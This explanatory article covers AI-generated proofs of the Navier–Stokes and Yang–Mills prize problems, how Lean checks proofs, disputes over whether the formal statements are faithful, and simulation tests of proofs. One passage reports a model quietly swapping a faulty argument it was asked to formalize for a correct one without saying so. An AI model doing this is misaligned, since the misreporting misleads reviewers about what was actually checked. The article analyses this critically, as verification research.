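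### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, which they treat as continuous instead of as a crowd of molecules. Engineers and forecasters use them for aircraft, blood flow and the weather. For a fluid of constant density that nothing can compress, they are

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ**u** + **f**

∇ · **u** = 0

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid with velocity **u**. The right side adds the push from differences in pressure *p*, the friction within the fluid (its viscosity, *ν*), and any outside force **f**. The second equation means that fluid cannot pile up anywhere. Most of the difficulty comes from the term (**u** · ∇)**u**, in which the velocity multiplies its own variation in space, so fast motion can amplify itself. Viscosity counteracts this by evening out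 differences in speed.

Mathematicians did not know whether viscosity always prevents a smooth flow from "blowing up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but not that they stay smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a $1 million prize for a proof of any one of four statements. In statements A and B, a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever, either in unlimited space (A) or in a pattern that repeats (B). In statements C and D, some smooth starting flow and smooth outside force lead to a breakdown in those same settings.

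OpenAI's models proved C and D, which solves the problem as written. But Scientific American describes the outside force as an often-overlooked part of the problem, and many experts had been thinking of the version without one.

In OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, the fluid starts at rest. A smooth force acts on it in a limited region for a limited time, and at time 1 the speed becomes infinite, although the kinetic energy stays bounded. If the force didn't have to be smooth, it would be easy to write down a flow that blows up, put it into the first equation, and call whatever is left over **f**. The hard part is to find a flow for which **f** stays smooth up to and through the moment of blowup.

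The flow that the models found is a shrinking vortex. Fluid spirals inwards and escapes up and down along the axis, so the core gets thinner and spins faster. If *τ* is the time left before the blowup, the core's radius shrinks like *τ*^(1/2), its height like *τ*^(1/2 − *h*), and its speed grows like *τ*^(−1/2 − *h*), where *h* is a fixed number below 1/100. The energy in the core goes as the speed squared times the volume:

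*τ*^(−1 − 2*h*) × *τ*^(3/2 − *h*) = *τ*^(1/2 − 3*h*)

This tends to zero, so the speed can become infinite without infinite energy. If *h* is 0.005, then when the remaining time has fallen by a factor of 10,000, the core is 100 times thinner and the fluid in it moves about 105 times as fast, but the core holds only about 1/87 as much energy.

The vortex alone isn't enough, because the leftover force would still become infinite in a ring around the core, where it joins the calmer fluid outside. The models added small oscillating pulses in this ring. A tiny outside force starts each pulse, the vortex makes it grow, and viscosity later damps it. The pulses carry momentum, and the models arranged them so that this transport cancels the infinite part of the leftover force. Further corrections remove the remaining errors.

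### The search

OpenAI began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it used an internal model considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra and assigned separate groups of AI agents to prove either A and B or C and D. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, blowup in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution as a starting point.

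The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. They exchanged 2.7 million messages, produced about 130 billion tokens, and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. At roughly three words for every four tokens, and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 740 years of nonstop reading to get through it all. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the Lean version and get it through the check. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the Navier–Stokes search cost $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

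People had already done much of the work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combine infinitely many layers of flow, none of which blows up on its own. The UCLA mathematician Terence Tao explained in a post how this works (Tao, 2026). The large, slow motions amplify small ripples until the ripples dominate, and the next layer builds on them. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had obtained blowup this way, but only with forces that were not smooth enough for the prize. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, also working with AI, had just overcome that obstacle for the Euler equations. They and OpenAI dispute how much OpenAI's effort owed to theirs.

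### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, like the types "number" and "text" in a programming language, and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "*P* implies *Q*" is a function that turns any proof of *P* into a proof of *Q*. A proof of a statement about every number *n* is a function that takes *n* and returns a proof for that *n*. To check a proof, Lean only has to confirm that the object has the stated type.

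A complete example takes three lines:

```lean
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n
theorem double_two : double 2 = 4 := rfl
#print axioms double_two
```

The first line defines doubling a natural number as adding it to itself. The second line gives a theorem's name, then its statement after the colon, then its proof after the symbol `:=`. The proof is the single term `rfl`, which stands for the rule that anything equals itself. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, replaces `double 2` with 2 + 2, computes 4, finds the same number on both sides and accepts the proof. It would reject the line if the statement were `double 2 = 5`. The third line is a command that lists the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that the theorem relies on. In this case there are none.

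For a long theorem, people or AI models write instructions that other parts of Lean use to build the full term. The kernel checks the finished term, so it doesn't matter if those parts are large or the AI model is unreliable. The kernel is small enough for people to examine closely, and others have written their own versions. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, a group of mathematicians ran several independent checkers over its 17 million lines. The Navier–Stokes code, in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, comes with instructions for checking it with a separate program called Comparator.

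The list of axioms for a proof in advanced mathematics usually has three entries. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other (`propext`), one lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty (`Classical.choice`), and one lets a proof merge objects that count as equivalent (`Quot.sound`). uda-lab's *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, which proves the existence of generalised solutions like Leray's, lists exactly these three. An author can leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`, and Lean will still process the file, but `sorryAx` then appears in the list. A reader can therefore check even a million-line proof for such gaps by reading the list.

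If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and the listed axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. People still have to check that the definitions mean what they should. If someone had typed `n * n` in the first line of the example, the second line would still pass, because 2 × 2 is also 4.

The check also has no bearing on whether real fluids behave this way. Water is made of molecules, and the equations no longer describe it at a blowup.

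### What readers said about the paper

Few mathematicians doubted the theorem, because the Lean code had passed the computer check, but the paper was hard to learn from. Two weeks after the announcement, James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper was "not written for humans". He complained that it does not explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how the idea connects to other problems. He thought it could still help the field after serious rewriting.

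The paper offers some motivation, opening with four pages on the physics of the vortex and then an 18-page outline of the proof. A reader can see from these, without exact calculation, why the energy stays finite and why the vortex needs pulses, which is the kind of ability de Regt and Dieks ask for. The trouble is mostly in the roughly 140 pages of constructions and estimates that follow. Someone who wants to adapt the method needs to know which of those estimates contain a new idea and which any specialist could have supplied. The section on previous work also omits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, so readers who know their method get no help seeing where this one resembles it.

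Haste probably made the proof harder to read, since OpenAI published it three days after its agents finished. But the problem was not limited to OpenAI's system. Quanta Magazine reports that in a statement on 7 September, Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". The two had planned to keep improving their three Euler papers but released them early because of OpenAI's work. Buckmaster apologised for one of them, which he called "AI slop", though he told NPR that the introduction to their work at least had all the key ideas.

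Tao warned on 3 September, five days before the announcement, that a company could use enormous computing power to solve the problem in private and add almost nothing to mathematics (eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI*, 2026). Afterwards he wrote in a post that the problem had been solved "at the cost of lessons learned, insights gained, collaborations formed" (quoted in The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics*, 2026). Mathematicians value a hard problem partly for the methods they have to invent to solve it, and they cannot learn those methods from an answer nobody can follow.

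### Two different proofs

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) begin their discussion of the mismatch between the paper and the code, in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, by showing that a model can translate a wrong proof into a correct one. Their first example is the true claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument for it that factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model instead returned a proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted this proof, which could mislead someone into thinking the original argument had been checked.

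They then compared OpenAI's paper with its code and examined two differences in detail. One is in a step that undoes a derivative of a repeating pattern *F* in two dimensions. The paper requires *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* to control *m* derivatives of the result, while the corresponding Lean theorem requires *m* + 5.

The reason is easiest to see by splitting *F* into waves of frequency *k*. Taking *m* derivatives can multiply a wave by |*k*|^*m*, and undoing the original derivative can cost one more factor of |*k*|. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves fade like |*k*|^(−*m* − 4). Together these leave

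|*k*|^(*m* + 1) × |*k*|^(−*m* − 4) = |*k*|^(−3)

In two dimensions the sum over all frequencies is finite for any power below −2, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses the power −4, which also gives a finite sum but requires a fifth derivative. That derivative exists because *F* is infinitely smooth.

The other, deeper difference is in how the proof shows that the blowup is unavoidable. The proof has to rule out a second, well-behaved flow that starts from rest under the same force, and one step limits the effect of the pressure on the difference between two such flows. The paper's limit depends on the size of that difference, while the limit in the Lean code also depends on how steeply the difference varies in space. To prove its limit, the paper cites a known theorem about certain integral operators, whereas the Lean proof uses an easier special case and an additional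 inequality. This may be because a citation is not enough in Lean. Every fact needs a formal proof, either in the library or in the new code, so using easier facts can save a lot of work.

Neither difference affects the truth of the theorem, because a theorem can have many proofs. A model formalizing a proof typically starts from a fixed formal statement, uses the written argument as a guide, and revises its code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only whether the code proves the statement, not whether it follows the paper. If a written step is wrong, or just awkward to formalize, replacing it may be easiest.

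Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean check does not show the paper to be free of errors, though they do not claim that it contains any. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models might have produced two distinct proofs. Its code repository describes the contents as formalizations of the "results" in the papers, which is accurate if "results" means the main theorems and not the arguments for them.

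So mathematicians still have to referee the 166 pages in the ordinary way. A false lemma in the paper would not invalidate the theorem, but other people might reuse the lemma, believing that a computer had checked it.

Translating the Lean proof back into English would not be enough, because someone would have to check the translation. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every possible ambiguity in mathematical writing. That result covers all conceivable texts, so it does not rule out tools that compare most real papers with their code reasonably well. When the researchers directed GPT-6 Astra to each of the two passages, it described the discrepancy in under four minutes. But confirming such an answer by hand took them a long time, and they expect there are more mismatches.

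### Good writing and sound arguments

The way a proof was written used to help mathematicians judge it. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, published before the September announcement, Tao says that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible writer and would emphasise the wrong things. So an experienced reader could grow suspicious before finding the mistake. "But AI has broken that signal," he says, because a model can present a false argument as fluently as a true one.

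OpenAI's paper is the opposite case, a badly written text with a true theorem. Writing style is now weak evidence of whether a proof is correct. Tao thought that requiring AI systems to produce proofs in a formal language would mostly solve the problem of convincing but wrong arguments. It does for the theorem itself, but the wrong factorisation that became a correct Lean proof shows that the accompanying text can still be wrong.

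Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, is less troubled by proofs that nobody understands as a whole. He told Live Science that such papers already exist, for example with 20 authors who each understand their own part. Mathematicians were also using computers in proofs by 1976, when they reduced the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, to thousands of cases and had a computer check them. But a machine-written proof may have long stretches that nobody can explain, whereas the people behind the 1976 proof knew what the computer was checking and why, and each of Buzzard's 20 authors can explain one part.

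### Attempts to explain the result, and a stronger theorem

On 21 September OpenAI announced an independent group of mathematicians to help review and spread its results. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist who had signed a statement criticising the AI companies, joined it. The group has no say over how fast OpenAI pursues new results. At a meeting at the Royal Society in London at the end of October, mathematicians were still complaining about papers from AI laboratories that people can hardly understand, and Buzzard said the laboratories were doing only one part of the job. In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, the economist Filipe Campante argues that people who can work out what an AI system has done will be in greater demand.

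On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge published a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. This is a stronger result than OpenAI's, which allowed a force and so only needed the leftover in the equation to be smooth. Without a force, the leftover has to be exactly zero at every point and every moment before the blowup. On the same day, they and Matei Coiculescu released a proof of blowup without a force for the Euler equations.

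In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) listed the new results by how "digested" they were. He put the Euler proof first, calling it human-readable, and the Navier–Stokes proof second.

His list did not include OpenAI's September paper, so it is not a direct comparison, but the November proof has some clear advantages for a reader. It is 79 pages long, less than half the length of OpenAI's. Its authors had spent about a year on the general approach and could explain it. When they announced their first results in September, Buckmaster explained some of the key ideas to Tao by phone, which Tao called a refreshing change from communicating through AI. But part of the November proof rests on a numerical certificate, a set of computed values that a reader cannot reconstruct from the text. The authors had not released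 the certificate when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* appeared later that month.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also from 20 November, came with far less explanation. He published the Lean code and a four-page note instead of a full paper. Claude had supplied key steps, and Alpöge wrote in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in those parts and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

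## The Yang–Mills proof: a million lines of checked code and a dispute over what was proved

Mathematicians can state the Navier–Stokes problem with standard tools such as derivatives, so few people disputed that OpenAI's Lean theorem answered the right question. OpenAI's next Millennium Prize result was harder to judge. On 26 October 2026 the company announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, the basis of most of particle physics. The written proof has 1,147 pages, about seven times as many as the Navier–Stokes paper, and the Lean version has about a million lines. Five physicists accepted the result on 10 November, although they did not fully understand the written proof. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objected that the prize rules exclude the kind of existence the model had proved.

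### A field that acts on itself

Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down their theory in 1954 (4 gravitons, *Yang-Mills Exists*, 2026). Physicists now use theories of this type to describe electromagnetism and both nuclear forces, and the Indian newspaper Mint reports that their predictions match experiments extremely well.

The theory generalises electromagnetism. Physicists describe the electromagnetic field with a potential *A*, which has four components at every point of spacetime, and get the electric and magnetic fields from the way *A* varies. Yang and Mills replaced the components, which are ordinary numbers, with matrices. The field strength then becomes

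*F*ᵢⱼ = ∂ᵢ*A*ⱼ − ∂ⱼ*A*ᵢ + (*A*ᵢ*A*ⱼ − *A*ⱼ*A*ᵢ)

where *i* and *j* each stand for one of the four directions. For ordinary numbers the bracket is zero. For matrices the order of multiplication matters, so the bracket usually isn't zero, and the field acts on itself. Two beams of light pass through each other, but gluons attract and scatter other gluons.

In the quantum theory, every possible field contributes to the result of a measurement. Mathematicians usually treat time as a fourth direction of space here, because the contributions then behave like probabilities. The average value of a quantity *O* is

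⟨*O*⟩ = (1/*Z*) ∫ *O*(*A*) e^(−*S*(*A*)) d*A*

where *S*(*A*) adds up the squared field strength over all of spacetime and divides it by the square of the coupling *g*, and *Z* makes the weights add up to 1. The difficulty is that *A* has a value at infinitely many points, so the integral has infinitely many variables, and for Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions nobody had shown that it was well defined.

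### Existence and the mass gap

Physicists avoid the problem by replacing spacetime with a grid and putting one matrix on each link between neighbouring points. A grid with 32 points in each direction has about 4.2 million links. For the strong force, each matrix depends on 8 numbers, so the integral has about 34 million variables. The integral is still well defined, and physicists have estimated such integrals by computer for decades.

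To get rid of the grid, mathematicians must shrink its spacing *a* to zero and let its total size grow without limit. Roughly speaking, the theory exists if the averages approach definite values in this limit and those values obey the axioms of a quantum field theory. For example, the values must stay the same when everything is rotated, even though a grid has preferred directions.

The coupling has to change as the grid gets finer. For the strong force without quarks, it follows approximately

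*g*² ≈ 7.2 / ln(*ℓ*/*a*)

where *ℓ* is a fixed length comparable to the size of a proton. If the spacing is a thousandth of *ℓ*, *g*² is about 1.04, and if it is a millionth, *g*² is about 0.52. David Gross, who chaired the committee of physicists, shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics for discovering this weakening at short distances. A weak coupling makes estimates easier, but it weakens so slowly that small errors could build up over the many scales between *a* and *ℓ*.

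In the 1980s Tadeusz Balaban set out to control those scales one at a time. His method averages the field over small blocks to get a coarser grid, works out how the weights must change to compensate, and then repeats. If each step doubles the spacing, a grid a thousand times finer than *ℓ* needs about 10 steps and one a million times finer needs about 20. The error bounds must hold for any number of steps. OpenAI's proof builds on Balaban's techniques. Edward Witten of the Institute for Advanced Study, who wrote the official description of the prize problem with Arthur Jaffe, told Mint that Balaban's programme had faced no obvious obstacle but was very complicated. He thinks ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s.

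Balaban worked in a finite box whose opposite sides are joined. Jaffe and Witten, in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, expected that an extension of known methods could construct the theory in such a box, but saw no way to make the box infinite. Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*, reports that OpenAI's work does not show that the infinite-volume limit is unique, which matters for Woit's objection.

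The prize also requires proof of a mass gap, a minimum energy *Δ* greater than zero for any disturbance of the vacuum. With a gap, correlations between measurements a distance *r* apart fall off at least as fast as e^(−*Δr*), in suitable units. Electromagnetism has no gap, because photons are massless and can have arbitrarily little energy, and its forces act over long distances. Gluons, which carry the strong force, are also massless in the classical equations, yet the strong force hardly reaches beyond the atomic nucleus. Experiments and simulations support a gap in the full quantum theory, but nobody has proved it exists.

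A proof is much easier on a grid of fixed spacing with a strong coupling. Reservoir's *lgt*, a library of Lean code, has contained a complete proof for that case since May 2026. But removing the grid means moving towards weak coupling, where a method designed for strong coupling no longer works. The OpenAI proof does not help with the gap either. Witten knows of no work like Balaban's that a model could build on there, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

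### What the committee did

OpenAI dates the written proof to 9 September and the finished Lean version to 16 October. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the company published its mathematics and computer science results on 26 October but left the release of the physics material to an outside group. Its members were Gross, Jaffe, Michael Douglas of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook. The group called itself a shepherding committee and kept the proof private because its members "would like to be convinced that it is correct", as quoted in Hindustan Times.

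On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the definitions and problem statement in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the Lean version with the written argument. A week later they accepted the result and published the Lean code, but not the 1,147 pages, which, according to Mint, they "do not claim to fully understand".

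Douglas and colleagues released the written proof and all their other OpenAI material on 25 November, after what they called a good deal of controversy. In a statement that day, they said the check had turned up two problems. The theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the model had constructed Yang–Mills theory, and OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work it relied on. They saw these faults as a good argument for withholding such material for a short, fixed period, but conceded that a group applying that policy should not set it. Woit replied that OpenAI had already publicised its claims, so the month of secrecy had only prevented other experts from challenging them.

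### Accepting a proof without reading it

Reading a million lines at ten seconds each would take about 2,800 hours, or 69 working weeks of 40 hours. Five people reading around the clock for the 15 days between the announcement and the committee's verdict would have had 1,800 hours in total. Ten seconds a line is quick for a reader who wants to understand the argument.

The committee did not need to do this, because Lean's kernel had checked every step. A reader who trusts the kernel only has to examine the theorem's statement and the definitions it depends on. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a project that teaches Lean to mathematicians, gives line counts for several other large pieces of Lean code. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out about a week after that post, and IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) gives its length as 17 million lines. The table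 shows the reading time for each at ten seconds a line.

| Lean code | Lines | Hours to read |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, full proof | 17 million | 47,200 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, full proof | 13 million | 36,100 |
| Yang–Mills existence, full proof | about 1 million | 2,800 |
| Hodge conjecture, statement only | over 10,000 | 28 |
| Classification of finite simple groups, definitions needed for the statement | about 5,600 | 16 |

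A specialist could read the definitions behind the classification in two or three days, though checking them would take longer. For Yang–Mills, the definitions are likely to be the hardest part to judge, because the theorem depends on what counts as a quantum field theory. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) notes that PhysLean, a physics library in Lean, does not yet define one. The committee was unusually well placed to supply a definition, since Douglas had co-written a 2026 paper on formalizing quantum field theory (cited in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, 2026).

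Antipov reports that the committee's members used OpenAI's own model, Astra, to help them study the code, which makes the committee a little less independent. This doesn't affect the kernel's check, but a subtle error in Astra's interpretation of the definitions might have misled the members who relied on it.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the question of whether a formal statement says the same thing as the informal claim it stands for. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3,

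*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The author forgot to require that *a*, *b* and *c* be positive.

Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake, because no proof exists. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the statement can still be proved. Suppose someone wants to show that *x*³ = 4*x* has a positive solution but writes only that it has a solution. Lean will accept *x* = 0 as proof, although the positive solution is *x* = 2. An impossible condition is worse still, because it allows any conclusion to be proved. For example, any claim about all natural numbers smaller than zero is provable, because there are none.

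A successful proof is therefore some evidence of faithfulness, but it mostly protects against mistakes that would make the theorem false. Axiom Math's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups has to define 26 exceptional groups, called sporadic groups. Xena has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully, and considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that they are right. If the code had defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But a definition accidentally so broad that it covered every simple group would make the theorem worthless while leaving it true.

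OpenAI's original Yang–Mills test seems to have been weak in this second way. The theorem has to show that a quantum field theory satisfies the axioms and also tie that result to Yang–Mills theory in particular. Satisfying the axioms is not enough, since a theory whose particles never interact satisfies them, and mathematicians have known how to build one for decades. Douglas and colleagues wrote stronger tests of their own, and the construction passed them. They now think that for a problem like this the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced", because a computer can settle whether the proof is valid.

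### Woit's objection

Woit cited the official problem description, in which Jaffe and Witten exclude "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution unless other techniques also establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the axioms. He wrote that OpenAI had produced exactly the excluded kind of proof and had not established a mass gap or anything comparable. He did not claim that the Lean proof contains an error.

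A compactness argument proves that a limit exists without identifying it. For example, the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … does not converge, but every term lies between −1 and 1. By a standard theorem, any sequence bounded in this way has a subsequence that converges. Here one subsequence converges to 1 and another to −1, so the theorem does not determine a unique limit.

In a grid theory, it is easy to show that such limits exist. Physicists often work with Wilson loops, which multiply the matrices along a closed path and reduce the product to a number between −1 and 1. Because these numbers always stay in that range, some sequence of finer and finer grids gives a limit for every loop's average. But the limits may all be zero, in which case the theory exists but describes nothing. A finer grid puts more links on a loop of the same physical length. If each link reduced the average by 1%, a loop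 of 100 links would average about 0.37, one of 1,000 links about 0.00004, and the limit would be zero. Yang–Mills averages shrink to zero in roughly this way unless physicists correct for it.

So the dispute is about which properties of the limit OpenAI's model proved. The proof doesn't show that the limit is unique, which suggests that Woit is right about the method, at least for the infinite-volume step, because compactness arguments typically don't establish uniqueness. There might therefore be several limits, each giving a different Yang–Mills theory. Having several limits is not always a defect, since an infinitely large magnet below its critical temperature has one limit magnetised upwards and another magnetised downwards, and both are physically real.

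The committee's stronger tests weaken the harshest reading of the objection. If they show that the limit is an interacting Yang–Mills theory and obeys the axioms, the exception in the clause could apply. The statement of 25 November neither describes the tests nor mentions weak existence, so it does not settle the matter. Jaffe co-wrote the clause and sits on the committee, so the members probably did not overlook it. His co-author Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", but did not expect it to change how physicists work. The model seems to have proved a substantial existence theorem, but whether it solved half of the prize problem is still in dispute.

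Woit's criticism of OpenAI's wider claims is easier to assess. In its October announcement, OpenAI also promised existence proofs for quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and gluons, and for a "unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics". Woit found that the second proof is for a theory without a Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass. OpenAI's description was therefore very generous at best. The committee released this material with the label "unassessed".

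### How other projects audit their statements

Xena went through the Lean code that came with OpenAI's large release of mathematics papers in October. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, so Lean had not checked the main result. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Xena suspects that it published some formalizations before they were complete.

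In the strictest audits, someone writes the intended theorem in a short file, separate from the proof, that uses only trusted definitions. The program Comparator then checks that the long proof establishes exactly that theorem. In a statement reprinted by IT之家, the Lean community describes doing this for Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The community had an advantage over the Yang–Mills committee, because Lean's standard library already contained the hypothesis and experts had vetted the wording. Two independent tools confirmed the match within about a day.

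The community also addressed the possibility of a fault in Lean itself. The kernel had a bug that could have made it accept a false proof, and Lean's lead developer published a report on it in August. People ran independent checkers on the Riemann hypothesis proof, and two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false result if ordinary set theory is sound.

When the definitions are new, people still have to read them. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes how AI agents formalized part of a famous result on what a referee can verify by questioning powerful computers that share entangled particles. The project's code includes 68 automatic checks that results use only the standard axioms and 228 checks that they contain no unproved steps. Comparator matched the main theorem to a separate statement. The project team and one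 of the mathematicians behind the original theorem then read that statement and every definition beneath it, down to Lean's basic terms, looking for weakened conclusions or extra assumptions.

Some projects cannot recruit the original author. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a study of 100 conjectures, used two AI models instead. One translated each Lean statement back into literal English, and the other compared the translation with the source and listed any changed conclusions, missing conditions or conditions that nothing could satisfy. The researchers told the translating model to preserve mistakes rather than repair them. This was sensible, since GPT-6 Astra had corrected a wrong factorisation without saying so when Bastounis and colleagues asked it to formalize a faulty argument. Even with this instruction, both models may miss the same error.

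*LeanReviewBench* (2026) measures how well reviewers can tell whether a whole Lean project matches the mathematics it is meant to express. It cites a note in which OpenAI sets out the scope of the Lean code for one of its results. If every release included such a note, readers would not have to find out for themselves which theorems were missing, such as the 38 in the Yang–Mills case.

### Testing a proof by simulation

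Auditing definitions doesn't give physicists a feel for why a theorem is true. In *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport*, Scardicchio and Sondhi (2026) tried another way to check a difficult human-written proof, by carrying out its central construction on a computer and measuring how often it worked.

The proof, by De Roeck, Giacomin, Huveneers and Prośniak, is about heat in a disordered chain of spins, which behave like tiny magnets. In 1958 Philip Anderson showed that disorder can trap a single quantum particle. Physicists still dispute whether disorder can keep whole systems of interacting particles trapped, because simulations of small systems have not settled what happens in large ones. De Roeck and his colleagues proved a more limited result: a long chain contains rare stretches through which heat barely passes, and these occur often enough to prevent normal conduction.

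Scardicchio and Sondhi studied a simple version with the energy

*H* = Σ *h*ᵢ*Z*ᵢ + Σ *J*ᵢ*Z*ᵢ*Z*ᵢ₊₁ + *t* Σ *X*ᵢ

*Z*ᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on which way spin *i* points, *X*ᵢ flips that spin, and *h*ᵢ and *J*ᵢ are random numbers between −1 and 1. If *t* is zero, no spin ever flips and no heat moves. For small *t*, the proof removes the flips through a series of changes of description, each of which leaves behind weaker flips involving more spins. Every change is a rotation through an angle of about

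*θ* = strength of the flip / energy the flip costs

If a flip takes almost no energy, the angle is large and the construction breaks down. Physicists call this a resonance. Scardicchio and Sondhi counted a stretch as resonant if any angle exceeded 1.

The rate at the first step can be worked out by hand. Flipping one spin changes the energy by 2|*h* ± *J* ± *J*′|, where the signs depend on its two neighbours. For each of the four combinations of signs, the chance that this change is below *t* is 3*t*/8 when *t* is small. Adding the four gives a failure rate of 3*t*/2 per spin, which agreed very well with the simulation. Later steps need a computer. The researchers simulated chains of 16 to 32 spins, well beyond what standard exact methods can handle. For chains of up to 14 spins, they confirmed that the energies matched an exact calculation.

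The chance of avoiding every resonance fell exponentially with the length of the chain, as the proof requires. The table compares the proof's guarantee with the measurements at *t* = 0.03.

| | Guaranteed by the proof | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per spin | 0.9987 | 0.0646 |
| Chance that 32 spins avoid every resonance | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.127 |

The measured chance is about thirteen orders of magnitude higher, though the paper's abstract gives a gap of six to seven orders of magnitude at the smallest couplings. In a chain of a million spins, the guaranteed rate implies a longest resonance-free stretch of roughly 14 spins, while the measured rate implies one of more than 200. Such stretches are exponentially rare, as the proof shows, but its constants, taken literally, give a very poor idea of how the material behaves.

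This comparison is a weak test, because the margin is so large that the simulation would have beaten the bound even if it had been off by a factor of a billion. The failure rates at the separate steps are more informative. At small *t*, they dropped quickly from one step to the next, as the argument requires for the total to stay finite. They also seemed to converge at around *t* = 0.08, which hints that the construction might stop working there.

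In their simulation, Scardicchio and Sondhi removed flips in a different order from the proof. They could not test one of the proof's two conditions, so they checked a consequence of it instead. The remaining flips became weaker with distance, as expected, but after the first step they were much stronger than the proof's formula allows. In one comparison, flips spanning three spins exceeded the formula's limit by a factor of about 470, and flips spanning five exceeded it by a factor of about 29,000. The researchers attribute this to the different order of steps, which is plausible but not yet shown. When they reran some cases with greater numerical precision, failures at the third step rose by about a quarter.

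They nonetheless recommend the approach for proofs made by AI, including those that AI has also formalized. Physicists have usually trusted a difficult result once several independent methods agreed on it. Other people can also repeat or extend a simulation without mastering the proof. Such a check is also less likely to misrepresent the physical system, because researchers start from the system itself rather than from someone's formal definition of it.

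Balaban's block averaging also proceeds step by step, so physicists could try something similar with the Yang–Mills proof. They could average the field on a small grid, follow how the coupling changes at each step, and compare the corrections with the bounds in the 1,147 pages. This would take far more computation than a chain of 32 spins. It would test the short-distance part of the proof, but not the infinite-volume limit that Woit disputes.

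## Teaching people what a network knows: AlphaZero and the grandmasters

A proof check or a simulation can show that a machine's result is right without explaining the ideas behind it. Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the proposal to coin new words for machine concepts, has tried to teach people such ideas directly. She and her colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, and taught them to four of the world's best players. The players chose AlphaZero's move in 25% of the test positions before the teaching and in 47% of a new set afterwards.

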